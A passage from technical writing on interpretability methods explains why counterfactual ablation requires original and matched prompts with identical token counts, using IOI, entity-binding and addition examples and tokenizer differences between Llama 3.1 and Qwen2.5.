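Counterfactual ablation is also hard to apply to new prompts because the original and matched prompts need the same number of tokens. The usual procedure replaces the activation at each position with the one at the same position in the matched prompt. If a researcher replaces the second "John" in a prompt ending "John gave a drink to" with a name that the model splits into two tokens, every later word moves by one position, and the procedure replaces the activation at "to" with the one at "drink". The model may then fail because it received information about the wrong word, regardless of what the component does with names.

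Rai and colleagues therefore changed as little of each prompt as possible. For IOI, they replaced the repeated name with another single name. For entity binding, they changed only the letter of the box in the question, and for addition they used another problem with the same number of tokens. Each new wording of a task needs its own matched prompts. A circuit that specifies token positions, as the original IOI circuit does, also has no direct counterpart in a sentence with a different structure.

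Prompts whose tokens align in one model may not align in another, because models divide text into tokens differently. To use the same IOI prompts across the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues had to choose names that are a single token in every model. Llama 3.1 treats "60" as one token, but Qwen2.5 splits it into two, so the logits at the end of "10 + 50 =" cover the whole answer in Llama and only its first digit in Qwen. Both groups of researchers searched for addition circuits only in Llama.
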